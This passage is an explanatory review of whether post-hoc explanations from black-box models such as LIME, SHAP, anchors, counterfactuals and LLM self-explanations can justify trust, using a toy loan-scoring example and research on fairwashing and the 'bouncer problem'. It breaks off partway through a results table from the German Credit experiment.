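# Whether post-hoc explanations from opaque AI systems can build user trust

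## What a post-hoc explanation is and who has to take it on trust

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a computer model's output, produced afterwards without changing the model. Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use statistical models to score people. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow, and post-hoc explanations are the most common way to give people reasons for their scores.

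*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a bank that tells an applicant it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have lent to her if she earned £45,000. She knows her income and that she was refused, but she can't check the explanation by entering £45,000 into the bank's model. The bank could have given her the same explanation even if the model had really marked her down for her neighbourhood. If she finds a better-paid job and applies again, the new decision will be some evidence, but by then the bank may have replaced the model.

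The bank's model is a black box to her, meaning that she, as the recipient of its decisions, cannot inspect how it works. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a program that American courts use widely in bail and parole decisions, is proprietary. Even the people who built a deep neural network usually cannot follow how it works, so the bank may not know whether the reason in its letter is the right one.

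The provider runs the model and issues the explanation. The recipient is the user or affected person who gets it. An auditor is a third party, or a group of recipients pooling their data, that tests the model or its explanations. An auditor may have thousands of decisions to examine, while a recipient such as an applicant has only one.

### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

How much a false explanation should worry anyone depends a good deal on what the provider wants. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94% of the held-back test posts right. Their explanation method, LIME, then showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were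 in the atheism class. The explanation exposed the high test score as largely an artefact of the dataset. Here the researchers produced the explanation for their own use. They had the model and the data, and a misleading explanation would have hurt only them.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between cooperative and adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, the provider and recipient of an explanation share the same goal. Debugging is the standard case, and another is a company building a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context, the two sides have opposing interests, as they do over loans, job applications, university places, bail and sentencing. A bank that refuses a loan can foresee that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, so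 it gains from giving one that is hard to contest.

The bank's explanation may still be true, but the incentive that kept the newsgroup researchers honest with themselves is missing. Both settings may use the same software. A bank's engineers can run LIME to find faults in the model, and the complaints department can paste output from the same program into a letter.

### How the main methods work

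Most of the methods need no knowledge of the model's inside. Somebody feeds it altered inputs and records how the output moves. One very small model will do to show what each of them produces. Suppose a bank computes

score = 2 × income + 3 × postcode

with income in some convenient unit and postcode a number that the bank attaches to each neighbourhood, and suppose it lends at a score of 4 or more. An applicant with income 1 and postcode 0 scores 2 and gets a refusal. Real systems take dozens or hundreds of inputs and rarely have a formula that fits on one line.

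LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, generates many variants of the case it is explaining, by deleting words at random from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on every variant and gives each a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, minimising the weighted squared error and allowing only a handful of inputs to have non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation. In a medical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

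Such a procedure would return the coefficients 2 and 3 if it were fitted to the raw numbers of the loan score with no limit on the inputs, because the score is already a linear formula. On a curved model, the coefficients hold only near the case, and if the model bends sharply even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges this and notes that the quality of the fit can be estimated on the sampled variants and shown to the user. This helps only if the provider chooses to show it.

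*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which addresses the slightly different question of how an applicant's score came to differ from the average. Like LIME, SHAP is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to an output. It starts with the model's average output over a reference population, then fills in the applicant's values one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Inputs not yet filled in are averaged over the reference population. Because the change from each input can depend on which ones were filled in before it, SHAP averages that input's changes over every possible order.

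If the reference population in the loan example has an average income of 2 and an average postcode of 1, its average score is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7.

| Order of filling in | Start | After first input | After second input | Income's step | Postcode's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 7 | 5 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Postcode, then income | 7 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −3 |

Both orders give the same result, so SHAP gives −2 for income and −3 for postcode, which add up to the whole gap between 7 and 2. For any linear score, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, here 2 × (1 − 2) for income and 3 × (0 − 1) for postcode. Averaging over the orders matters when inputs interact. If the score were income multiplied by postcode, and the reference population were a single person with income 2 and postcode 1, filling in income first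 would give −1 for each input, while filling in postcode first would give −2 for postcode and 0 for income. SHAP would average these to −0.5 for income and −1.5 for postcode.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution meets all three of their conditions. The contributions must sum to the output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input counts for at least as much as before. The attribution is unique only once someone has chosen how to treat missing inputs, and the same applicant gets different numbers if the reference population changes.

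A rule can be easier to use than a list of coefficients. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for an if-then rule, called an anchor, that almost always fixes the model's answer whatever the other inputs are. The search starts from an empty rule, which covers everybody, and tries adding one condition at a time. For each candidate, it samples cases that satisfy the rule and estimates the rule's precision, the share of those cases on which the model gives the same answer as in the original case. It keeps the best candidate and stops once precision has very probably reached a set level, 95% in the paper's experiments. Among rules that pass, it prefers the one that covers the most cases. On data from the Lending Club website, one anchor for a model that predicted bad loans was a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less. For the toy bank, "postcode 0 and income below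 2" is a perfect anchor for refusal. "Postcode 0" alone is not, since people from the same neighbourhood with an income of 2 get the loan.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change; the £45,000 sentence is one. To find such a statement, Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

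where f is the model, x the real input, y′ the output wanted and d a measure of distance. They raise λ step by step until the output comes close enough to y′. For the distance they suggest adding up the changes in all inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies across the population, because this tends to produce answers that alter only one or two things. The choice matters. When they tried a plain squared distance on a model that predicted law students' grades, the search proposed impossible values such as a race of 0.3 on a scale that had only 0 and 1.

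The toy applicant has at least two counterfactuals, since she would have got the loan with either an income of 2 or a postcode of 1. If the bank mentions only her income, its explanation is true but omits the postcode. Wachter and colleagues, who favour this kind of explanation, note that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the person's treatment depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

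Language models have added a method that involves no such search. In a self-explanation, the model states in words why it gave an answer. A user can ask for one afterwards, or can prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which is not strictly post-hoc, though people often read it the same way. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, stress that the model produces this account by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how that process went. If a bank had a language model read loan applications and asked it why it had refused one, the model might reply that the income was too low. It could write this without trying the application again with a higher income. Even so, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations do help to predict what a model will do.

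### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the interest in post-hoc explanations comes from the hope that they will lead people to trust AI systems. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of user studies, discusses this as the explainability-trust hypothesis and describes the evidence as mixed. Part of the difficulty is that writers use "trust" to mean several different things.

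Trust in the strict sense is an attitude. The applicant has it if she believes that the bank's model treated her properly, while knowing that it might not have. Reliance is behaviour, such as dropping her complaint or spending two years working towards £45,000. People can rely on a system without trusting it, for instance when there is no other bank to go to. Visser and colleagues use "overtrust" for relying on a system when one should not, and "disuse" for failing to rely on it when one should.

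Trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call a system trustworthy if it is capable of keeping to a "contract", meaning a stated thing it is supposed to do. Whether someone can trust a model therefore depends on what they are trusting it to do. A model may predict loan defaults very well and still be untrustworthy when the contract is to ignore where people live.

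Trust is warranted when someone holds it because of evidence that would have been different had the system been untrustworthy. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues illustrate the failure with trust based on a handsome user interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts a system because of its interface will often be right. But that trust is unwarranted, because if someone made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the system just as much. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, tampering with the model, and measuring again. In the bank's case, the test would replace the model with one that used only postcodes. If applicants still received the same letters about income, any trust based on the letters would stay the same.

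Warranted trust requires more than the right level of trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) separates the two, noting that trust can be appropriate to a system without being caused by the system's trustworthiness. When the applicant believes her bank's letter, her trust may match the bank's trustworthiness only by luck.

### Faithful, informative and checkable explanations

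An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reaches its outputs, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers who ask people to rate explanations measure only plausibility, because anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

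Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. In their invented example, a system highlights parts of a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they learn that highlighted punctuation accompanies errors, yet every explanation is false. In a courtroom, where a judge may take the explanation for the model's real reasoning, Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome.

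An unfaithful explanation can also make the provider look bad. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS's scores and included race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a program that doesn't. An explanation can therefore match a model's outputs closely without being faithful to how it works. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, and there is no settled way to measure it. Researchers use various indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of these tests can vary by task or model.

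Even a true explanation may be of little use. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, beyond what the single output already did. How much it does so depends on what the recipient already knows. Suppose the applicant in the toy example knows her score, the population averages, and that the score is a weighted sum. From the explanation's two numbers, −2 and −3, she can work out both weights and then predict the bank's answer to any applicant. If she doesn't know that the score is a weighted sum, the same two numbers fit many models that treat applicants similar to her quite differently.

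An explanation is uncheckable when nothing the recipient can observe would show it to be false, and unfalsifiable when no outsider could show it either. The sentence about £45,000 is uncheckable for the applicant on the day it arrives. It is not unfalsifiable, because an auditor with enough records might find someone who matched her in every other respect, earned £45,000 and was still refused by the same model. A statement that low income "contributed most" is much harder for the auditor to test, because it implies no particular decision about anyone else. Providers can exploit this difficulty by fairwashing, which means issuing explanations that make an unfair model look fair. A bank that scored neighbourhoods could send every applicant it refused a letter about income, and each applicant, reading only her own letter, would find that it stated her salary correctly.

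## The argument that an untestable explanation gives no reason to trust

If a bank's refusal letter states an applicant's salary correctly and gives a sensible reason for the decision, she may well trust the bank more afterwards. The idea that explanations increase trust is called the explainability-trust hypothesis. Kästner and colleagues named it in 2021, and Visser and colleagues note that many studies of explainable AI assume it. Experiments can test whether people's trust rises, but no survey of readers can settle whether the letter gives the applicant a good reason to trust the bank, because that depends on what evidence the letter provides.

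### Why an expert's reasons can earn trust

The best case for the hypothesis, as Bordt and colleagues reconstruct it, comes from how people deal with human experts. Someone who dislikes an expert's decision asks for the reasons and compares them with her own idea of how such a decision should be made. If they fit, she has some grounds for trusting the expert further. As she keeps dealing with the expert, she sees whether the predictions come true, and she can also take the reasons to another expert. For example, if a doctor blames a rash on a new washing powder, the patient can stop using it and see whether the rash clears. A doctor whose explanations keep failing such tests will lose patients.

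Explanations that worked this way would not always raise trust. Visser and colleagues report a suggestion by Kästner and colleagues that explanations sometimes lower trust because they expose faults the user would have missed, as LIME did with the newsgroup classifier. So a more plausible hypothesis is that explanations raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, repeat two conditions for explanations to raise trust: the user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match what she already considers acceptable. The loan applicant can decide whether income is an acceptable ground for refusing a loan, but she has no way to tell whether it was the ground for refusing hers.

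*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) distinguishes transparency, which shows people how a system operates, from explanation, which only represents it. It concludes that believing an explanation still takes some trust in the developer. An applicant who distrusts the bank therefore has just as much reason to distrust its letter.

### The argument in steps

Bordt and colleagues argue that the comparison with human experts depends on two conditions. People must be able to test the expert's reasons and decisions, if necessary by asking other experts. The expert must also expect to go on dealing with them, since otherwise losing a reputation for honesty would not harm the expert. A one-off letter from a bank that wants the applicant to leave without complaint meets neither condition.

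With the idea of warranted trust added, the argument runs like this:

1. An explanation gives someone a reason to trust a system only if she would have been less likely to receive it, or to see it hold up, had the system been untrustworthy.
2. That can happen in two ways: somebody tests the explanation, or the provider expects to lose by giving a false one.
3. The recipient of a post-hoc explanation of a black box cannot test it, and nobody tests it for her.
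4. A provider whose interests oppose hers, and who deals with her only once, does not expect to lose by giving a false explanation.
5. Therefore the explanation gives her no reason to trust the system.

Premise 1 follows from Bayes' theorem, the ordinary rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

odds after the letter = odds before × P(letter | trustworthy) / P(letter | untrustworthy)

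Suppose the applicant thinks it 70% likely that the bank's model ignores neighbourhoods, and that banks with such models would send a letter citing income to 90% of people like her. If banks that do mark down neighbourhoods would also send it to 90%, the letter should leave her confidence at 70%. But if some of those banks carelessly admit to using postcodes, perhaps only 60% of their applicants get the income letter. She is then 1.5 times as likely to get it from a bank that ignores neighbourhoods as from one that doesn't, and her confidence should rise to about 78%. "No reason" in the argument's conclusion is therefore slightly too strong. The income letter is weak evidence in the bank's favour, because the bank might have admitted to using postcodes, and the evidence is weaker the less likely banks that use them are to admit it.

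Premise 2 allows for cooperative contexts, where the provider loses by misleading the recipient. The provider's good character might also meet the condition, but the applicant would need evidence of it from outside the letter. The main disputes are over premises 3 and 4.

### What an applicant can test

Premise 3 is too sweeping because post-hoc explanations differ considerably in what they predict. Bordt and colleagues give two explanations that a bank might send to a Mr Smith after refusing him a loan. The first is that his low income was relevant to the refusal. The second is that he would have received the loan if he had earned 10,000 euros more.

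Nothing that happens to Mr Smith could contradict the claim that his income was relevant. If he reapplies with a higher income and the bank refuses him again, income may still have been relevant and something else decisive. The claim that an extra 10,000 euros of income would have changed the decision can be tested, however. If his income rises by that much while the model and the rest of his file stay the same, a second refusal shows that the claim was false.

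The same test can be used to sort the letters that the toy bank could send. The bank scores people by 2 × income + 3 × postcode and lends to those who score at least 4. The applicant has income 1 and postcode 0, and the average score is 7.

| What the letter says | What she could observe that would show it false | What it may leave out even if true |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income counted most" | Nothing | Every other input, and how the bank ranked them |
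| "Income −2, postcode −3" | A total that differs from the gap between her score and the average, if she knows both | What would have got her the loan |
| "We refuse everyone with postcode 0 and an income below 2" | A neighbour with a lower income than 2 who got the loan | That people from other postcodes get the loan on the same income |
| "With an income of 2 you would have got the loan" | A second refusal at income 2 by the same model | That a postcode of 1 would have been enough |

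The applicant can check only that the pair of numbers adds up to −5, even though it looks the most exact. A bank that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could report −5 for income and 0 for postcode, and the sum would still be right.

An applicant can test the last sentence only by getting a pay rise and applying again. By then the applicant will also be older and have different debts, so the bank can attribute a second refusal to those changes or to a new model. Mr Smith's sentence is therefore falsifiable, but an applicant will seldom be able to show the bank that it is false.

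An explanation can also pass a test and still mislead. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary bank that tells a woman she would have got her loan with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. This is true, but the bank deliberately leaves out that it would also have approved her had she been a man. She could make all three changes, get the loan, and trust the bank more for having kept its word. Her success would show that the explanation was accurate, but it would be no evidence that the model ignores gender, which she needs to trust the bank about and cannot test.

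### What an auditor could test

Someone who can run the model is better able to test an explanation than any applicant. Bordt and colleagues think that many explanations still could not be refuted, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. LIME and SHAP measure different things about the model, both sensible, and give different answers. An auditor with the source code could confirm that the bank ran its chosen method correctly and with reasonable settings, but could not show that the bank should have chosen another.

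Even the toy model can produce two correct explanations that disagree about which factor counted most. SHAP gave −2 for income and −3 for postcode, so postcode counted most. If the bank compares the applicant with a richer population whose average income is 4, SHAP gives −6 for income and −3 for postcode, so income counted most.

"Income counted most" is therefore unfalsifiable until the bank says what it means by "counted". Once the bank names its method, settings and reference population, an auditor who can run the model can repeat the calculation and catch a false figure. Premise 3 conflates vague explanations, which can't be tested until the bank states its method, with precise ones, which can be tested only by someone with access to the model.

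Bordt and colleagues also object that an auditor with access to the model has no use for the explanation. The auditor can test directly whether the model treats men and women differently, using data they choose, whereas the bank is unlikely to choose explanations that reveal such a difference. On this view, an explanation in an adversarial context is either untestable, because the auditor lacks access, or unnecessary. But Bordt and colleagues say more research is needed on what an auditor can establish by querying a model.

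The second half of the dilemma seems overstated for one kind of auditor. A consumer group that collects letters from its members cannot query the bank's model. It has only the decisions and explanations that people happened to receive. Those explanations are still useful to the group because each counterfactual commits the bank to a prediction about how it treats somebody else, which the group may be able to check against other letters. There are theorems about when outsiders in this position can detect a false explanation.

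*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system with a different logic. Showing that a bank's explanation is wrong would therefore not by itself get an applicant the loan, because the bank can withdraw the explanation and keep the decision.

### Reputation and liability

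An obvious reply to premise 4 is that the exchange is one-off only for the applicant. The bank sends thousands of letters and has a reputation to protect. Suppose each false letter has a one in a thousand chance of being exposed, independently of the others. A single false letter would then probably go undetected, but a bank that sends 5,000 has a 99% chance of having at least one exposed.

Repeated exchange keeps a provider honest only if its explanations can be tested. If customers can't test the claim, a bank could send a million letters saying "your income counted most" without risk of contradiction. The two conditions that Bordt and colleagues name, repeated exchange and testability, are therefore less independent than they look. Calculators meet both. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) observe in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that users trust calculators because of their consistent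 record of right answers. Anyone can also check an answer by redoing the sum.

Applicants might also compare their letters, as Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen suggest in their 2023 paper *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. Nicholson Price reviewed the paper in 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship. Babic and Cohen call post-hoc explanations insincere, meaning that they give plausible reasons that may not be the actual ones. Applicants who compare letters may soon find that the same system gave them different rules, and then their trust is likely to collapse.

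Honest letters would conflict too. As Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI*, the coefficients that LIME fits to Steve's case will not suit Stacey's. Two conflicting attributions are therefore weak evidence of bad faith. An applicant has much better evidence if they were refused despite meeting every condition in someone else's counterfactual letter and matching that person in all other respects.

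Legal liability could penalize false explanations where reputational damage doesn't, provided someone can prove they are false. According to Martens and colleagues, people who receive explanations currently have to judge their quality themselves. They support legal proposals that would shift the burden of proof to developers and require them to disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators beforehand. The work of proof would then at least fall to the party that has the model.

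But liability for the decision itself can make a selective explanation more tempting. In another of their examples, the maker of a self-driving car that has crashed wants to shift the blame, so it cites road conditions and human error, which may both be real causes, but doesn't mention that the car braked late.

Providers can also have legitimate reasons to be vague. Martens and colleagues note that the sentence "if your income were higher than $3,000, you would have been approved" reveals the bank's threshold. Precise explanations can also teach fraudsters what to avoid. An applicant shouldn't treat a vague letter as an admission of wrongdoing, but she should expect a bank to prefer explanations that nobody can test when it faces no outside pressure. Premise 4 holds except for providers that make precise claims where someone can check them.

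### Whether an approximation can still give understanding

Critics also call post-hoc explanations rationalisations, because they come from a simpler model than the one that made the decision. Defenders answer that a simplification can be false in places and still teach people something. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely assumes that gas molecules don't attract one another, but it predicts pressure well under ordinary conditions and helps students understand gases. LIME also simplifies deliberately, which makes its explanations easy to follow and shows which inputs hardly matter in cases similar to the one being explained.

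*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) develops this idea for scientific research with two principles. "Mediated understanding" means that knowledge comes from moving back and forth between the model's behaviour, the explanation method, subject expertise and experiment. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation has to be true only within limits its users openly acknowledge.

Oh's example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. They trained models on stained tissue images and used explanation methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The best model relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures rather than the beta cells usually considered central to the disease. The explanations also suggested that the islets, the clusters containing these cells, lay closer to fat cells in diabetic patients. The team then measured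 the distances in micrometres and found that the association held in a statistical model that allowed for age, sex and body mass index.

Nobody had to take the explanation on trust, because people could measure the tissue. Similarly, people accepted the gas law because they could check it against a pressure gauge. Oh limits the defence to open, accessible models used in science and excludes proprietary ones. Within those limits the defence succeeds, and it shows that an explanation can have value without being perfectly faithful. But it doesn't help an applicant whose bank keeps its model private.

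Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that a doctor who can predict how a system's output would change with its input has a functional understanding of the system, even if she doesn't know how it computes that output. They cite an experiment in which explanations made radiologists more accurate. They also question why software should meet a higher standard than people, since human experts often give reasons that don't match the mental process behind their judgment, and others rely on those reasons anyway.

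The two conditions in Bordt and colleagues' argument largely answer this question. Other doctors can dispute a radiologist's reasons by looking at the same scan, and later tests may show whether the lesion was there. They will also work with the radiologist again. Where a hospital uses an AI system in the same way, with doctors who see how its patients fare, its explanations can earn trust as a colleague's do. Hatherley and colleagues themselves would not rely on the explanation alone, but would combine it with what other writers call institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, why anyone should trust the company, what it did to avoid bias, and how it worked with the people who use the system.

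### When honest explanations fail

Good faith doesn't guarantee that an explanation will get across. Truong and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of two people who are honest, rational and eager to understand each other. The explainer's knowledge is a network of N concepts. The listener shares K of them, but neither person knows which. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a shared one and build a path from it. In the easiest version, where every concept connects directly to every other, the explainer simply tries one after another, and the average number of attempts is

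N / (K + 1)

If the explainer knows 300 concepts and 10 of them are shared, the average is about 27 attempts. If only one is shared, the average is 150. For a given number of shared concepts, the average grows as the explainer knows more.

Every attempt takes time, and every failure makes the pair less hopeful that they have much in common. Suppose they start by regarding every possible amount of overlap as equally likely. Their chance of success on the first attempt is a half. It drops to a third after one failure, a quarter after two and a fifth after three. If the time an attempt takes is worth more than a fifth of the value of success, they should give up after the third failure, even though they may still share a concept they haven't found. People who begin with a confident estimate of their common ground will rationally persist for longer.

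Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer explaining to a doctor how a random forest works, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The doctor is familiar with seeking a second opinion, which would be a good analogy to start with. But the engineer may never think of it during a short consultation and may start with the mathematics of training instead.

The applicant who gets a baffling letter can't infer from it that the bank has something to hide. But Truong and colleagues assume no conflict of interest in their model, and they defend this for AI by saying that machines have no incentive to withhold information, though the companies that run them often do. The model also assumes that the listener accepts any path the explainer offers, so it doesn't cover cases where the path is false. Truong and colleagues separately worry that language models can produce spurious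 explanations that sound good, and that people who find them satisfying may stop asking for better ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations arguing for an answer made it harder for users to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Because explanation will sometimes fail, Truong and colleagues conclude that people will have to trust some AI systems without it. They recommend that developers build, for each field, a record of reliability that others can verify independently.

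### Trust from a record of reliability

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) had already made a similar argument about medicine, that verified accuracy can matter more than an account of how a system gets its results. Babic and colleagues, drawing on London, illustrate this with paracetamol. Doctors have prescribed it for decades and it relieves pain, but researchers still don't fully understand how. People trust medicines like this because of clinical trials and the institutions that run and judge them. The American drug regulator's approval would give people little reason to trust a drug if they believed the regulator had no interest in patients' safety.

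The philosopher Juan Durán's computational reliabilism is a general theory of this kind. It holds that people can be justified in believing a system's results because a reliable process produced them, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Oh lists the three kinds of evidence for reliability that Durán proposes: sound design, implementation and maintenance of the algorithm; the use of established scientific theory and expert assessment; and acceptance by scientific communities after scrutiny. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) similarly proposes that experts verify the outputs and pass them on to users, who would rely on the experts much as patients rely on doctors without knowing pharmacology.

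A record of tested results satisfies premise 1 without any explanation, since a drug that didn't work would probably have failed its trials. But the record justifies trust only in what was tested, so a bank's success at predicting defaults is no evidence that it ignores neighbourhoods. Lending records also contain no repayments from people the bank turned away, so they don't reveal wrongful refusals. A record of correct outputs doesn't show that the explanations given with them are correct. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a study of news claims in which a quarter of GPT-4's explanations gave wrong reasons for correct labels.

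Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. They use the example to show that understanding is not sufficient for trust, since anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. The example also shows why people want explanations. The hospital's record of successful transplants could look excellent, so the drivers would learn about the rule only if someone told them, and a provider that uses such a rule has the most reason not to mention it.

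### Justification in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues think that people affected by a decision need a justification, which is different from an explanation. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has a blood-borne disease and can't be bothered to see his doctor. This explains why he gave blood but doesn't justify it, since he could have had a test without putting anyone at risk.

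According to Babic and colleagues, LIME and SHAP are meant to supply motivating reasons but cannot. A person can still give a justification, meaning a moral case for the decision, even when nobody knows how the model reached it. London quotes an older version of this idea from the designers of expert systems, who wanted a program to show why its recommendations were reasonable by the principles of the relevant field.

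Babic and colleagues' main analogy is with appeals courts. An appeals judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. She does not try to find out what really moved the trial judge, who may have decided as she did because she used to be a prosecutor. Babic and colleagues would treat AI decisions the same way, and they conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

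Babic and colleagues apply this to a queue of 100 patients waiting for kidneys. The 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, the 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health, and the algorithm puts all the white patients first. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57. One can see without looking inside the model that this order needs defending. Somebody might defend it by showing that a fair lottery produced it, but Babic and colleagues doubt that a lottery is a proper way to allocate organs in normal times.

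This avoids some of the difficulty with premise 3, because anyone can assess a moral argument. Whether "We treat the sickest first" is a good rule does not depend on what the software does. Babic and colleagues admit that decision makers can produce false justifications, but they still regard the duty to give one as a check on power, because it forces the decision maker to say something that others can scrutinise.

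A false justification can still waste the effort of the person who acts on it. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who turns down an upgrade to the office computers, citing the budget, when his real worry is what the upgrade would do to his own job. A lack of money is a good reason to refuse, but he will still refuse if the staff find the money. Similarly, a loan applicant who spends two years raising her income to £45,000 will be refused again if the bank's real reason was her neighbourhood, however sensible a minimum income may be as lending policy.

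The comparison with appeals also assumes that the reviewer can see the evidence, as an appeals judge can see the trial record. An applicant has only one decision and one letter, and she can't tell from those whether the bank follows the policy it defends. Babic and colleagues' example of a flu outbreak shows what it would take to find out. A hospital says it treats the sickest patients first, but it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The white patients may be sicker, or the hospital's measure of sickness may miss cases among Black patients. To tell which, someone would need the outcomes for both groups and an independent measure of how ill the patients were. An auditor might obtain these, but a patient the hospital has turned away cannot.

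## Proofs about whether outsiders can detect a false explanation

An applicant who suspects that her bank has lied about the reasons for its decision can first examine the bank's letter to her, then send in test applications or compare letters with other customers. Computer scientists have proved how well outsiders can detect false explanations with these methods when they see only the inputs, decisions and explanations, not the model.

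### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that explains its decisions online to a nightclub bouncer. Because it is illegal to turn people away for the colour of their skin, a bouncer who does so will blame something else, such as their shoes.

The bouncer problem is to work out, from a given number of decisions and explanations, whether a model is legitimate. A model's inputs are either legitimate or forbidden, and the model is legitimate if changing the forbidden inputs never changes its decision. An input can be forbidden because the law prohibits its use or because the provider wants to keep it secret.

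To avoid detection, the provider must give a reason that is true of the recipient and fits the decision. A bouncer, for example, can't turn a guest away for wearing white shoes if her shoes are black. The recipient can check this, but she can't check whether the stated reason would lead to the same decision for everyone else it applies to.

This allows what Le Merrer and Trédan call a Public Relations attack. The provider decides with its real model, which uses forbidden inputs. It then invents a second model that uses only legitimate inputs and gives this person the same decision, and it explains that one instead. Suppose the law forbids the toy bank to use postcodes. When the bank refuses the applicant with income 1 and postcode 0, it invents the rule "refuse everyone with an income below 2" and sends her an explanation based on that rule. The explanation states her income correctly, and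 the rule would refuse her.

A suitable rule always exists, because the provider can always use one that refuses only this person. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that half of all possible legitimate models would work. For example, if income can only be 0, 1 or 2, there are eight possible rules based on income alone, and four of them refuse an income of 1.

Nobody can therefore solve the bouncer problem from a single explanation. A bank that really refused everyone with an income below 2 could have sent the applicant the same decision and letter, so she can't tell from them whether her bank applies that rule, even with more computing power or expertise.

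The attack also takes little computation. A decision tree reaches its decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. Le Merrer and Trédan's program copies the tree, deletes every question about a forbidden input, and joins the remaining branches followed for the person receiving the explanation. In their example, a club that takes age into account turns away a 62-year-old in disguise, and the explanation mentions only the disguise, even though a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in.

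### Catching the provider with a second case

Le Merrer and Trédan call those two guests an incoherent pair, because they have the same legitimate inputs but got different decisions. A model has such a pair if and only if it uses a forbidden input, so an outsider who could try every possible input would always expose a dishonest provider. With the toy bank, one more application would be enough, since someone with income 1 and postcode 1 scores 5 and gets the loan. But a model with dozens of inputs has far too many combinations to try, and finding no incoherent pair among some of them doesn't prove that the provider is honest.

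The search time depends on how much the forbidden inputs affect the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan tested this on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 inputs. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict who was a bad risk, with an average accuracy of about 77%. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden inputs. They then took 50 customers who were not in the training data, replaced each one's forbidden inputs with those of each of the other 49, and counted how often the decision changed.

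| Forbidden inputs swapped | Share of swaps that changed the decision | Pairs needed for 99% confidence | Pairs needed for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
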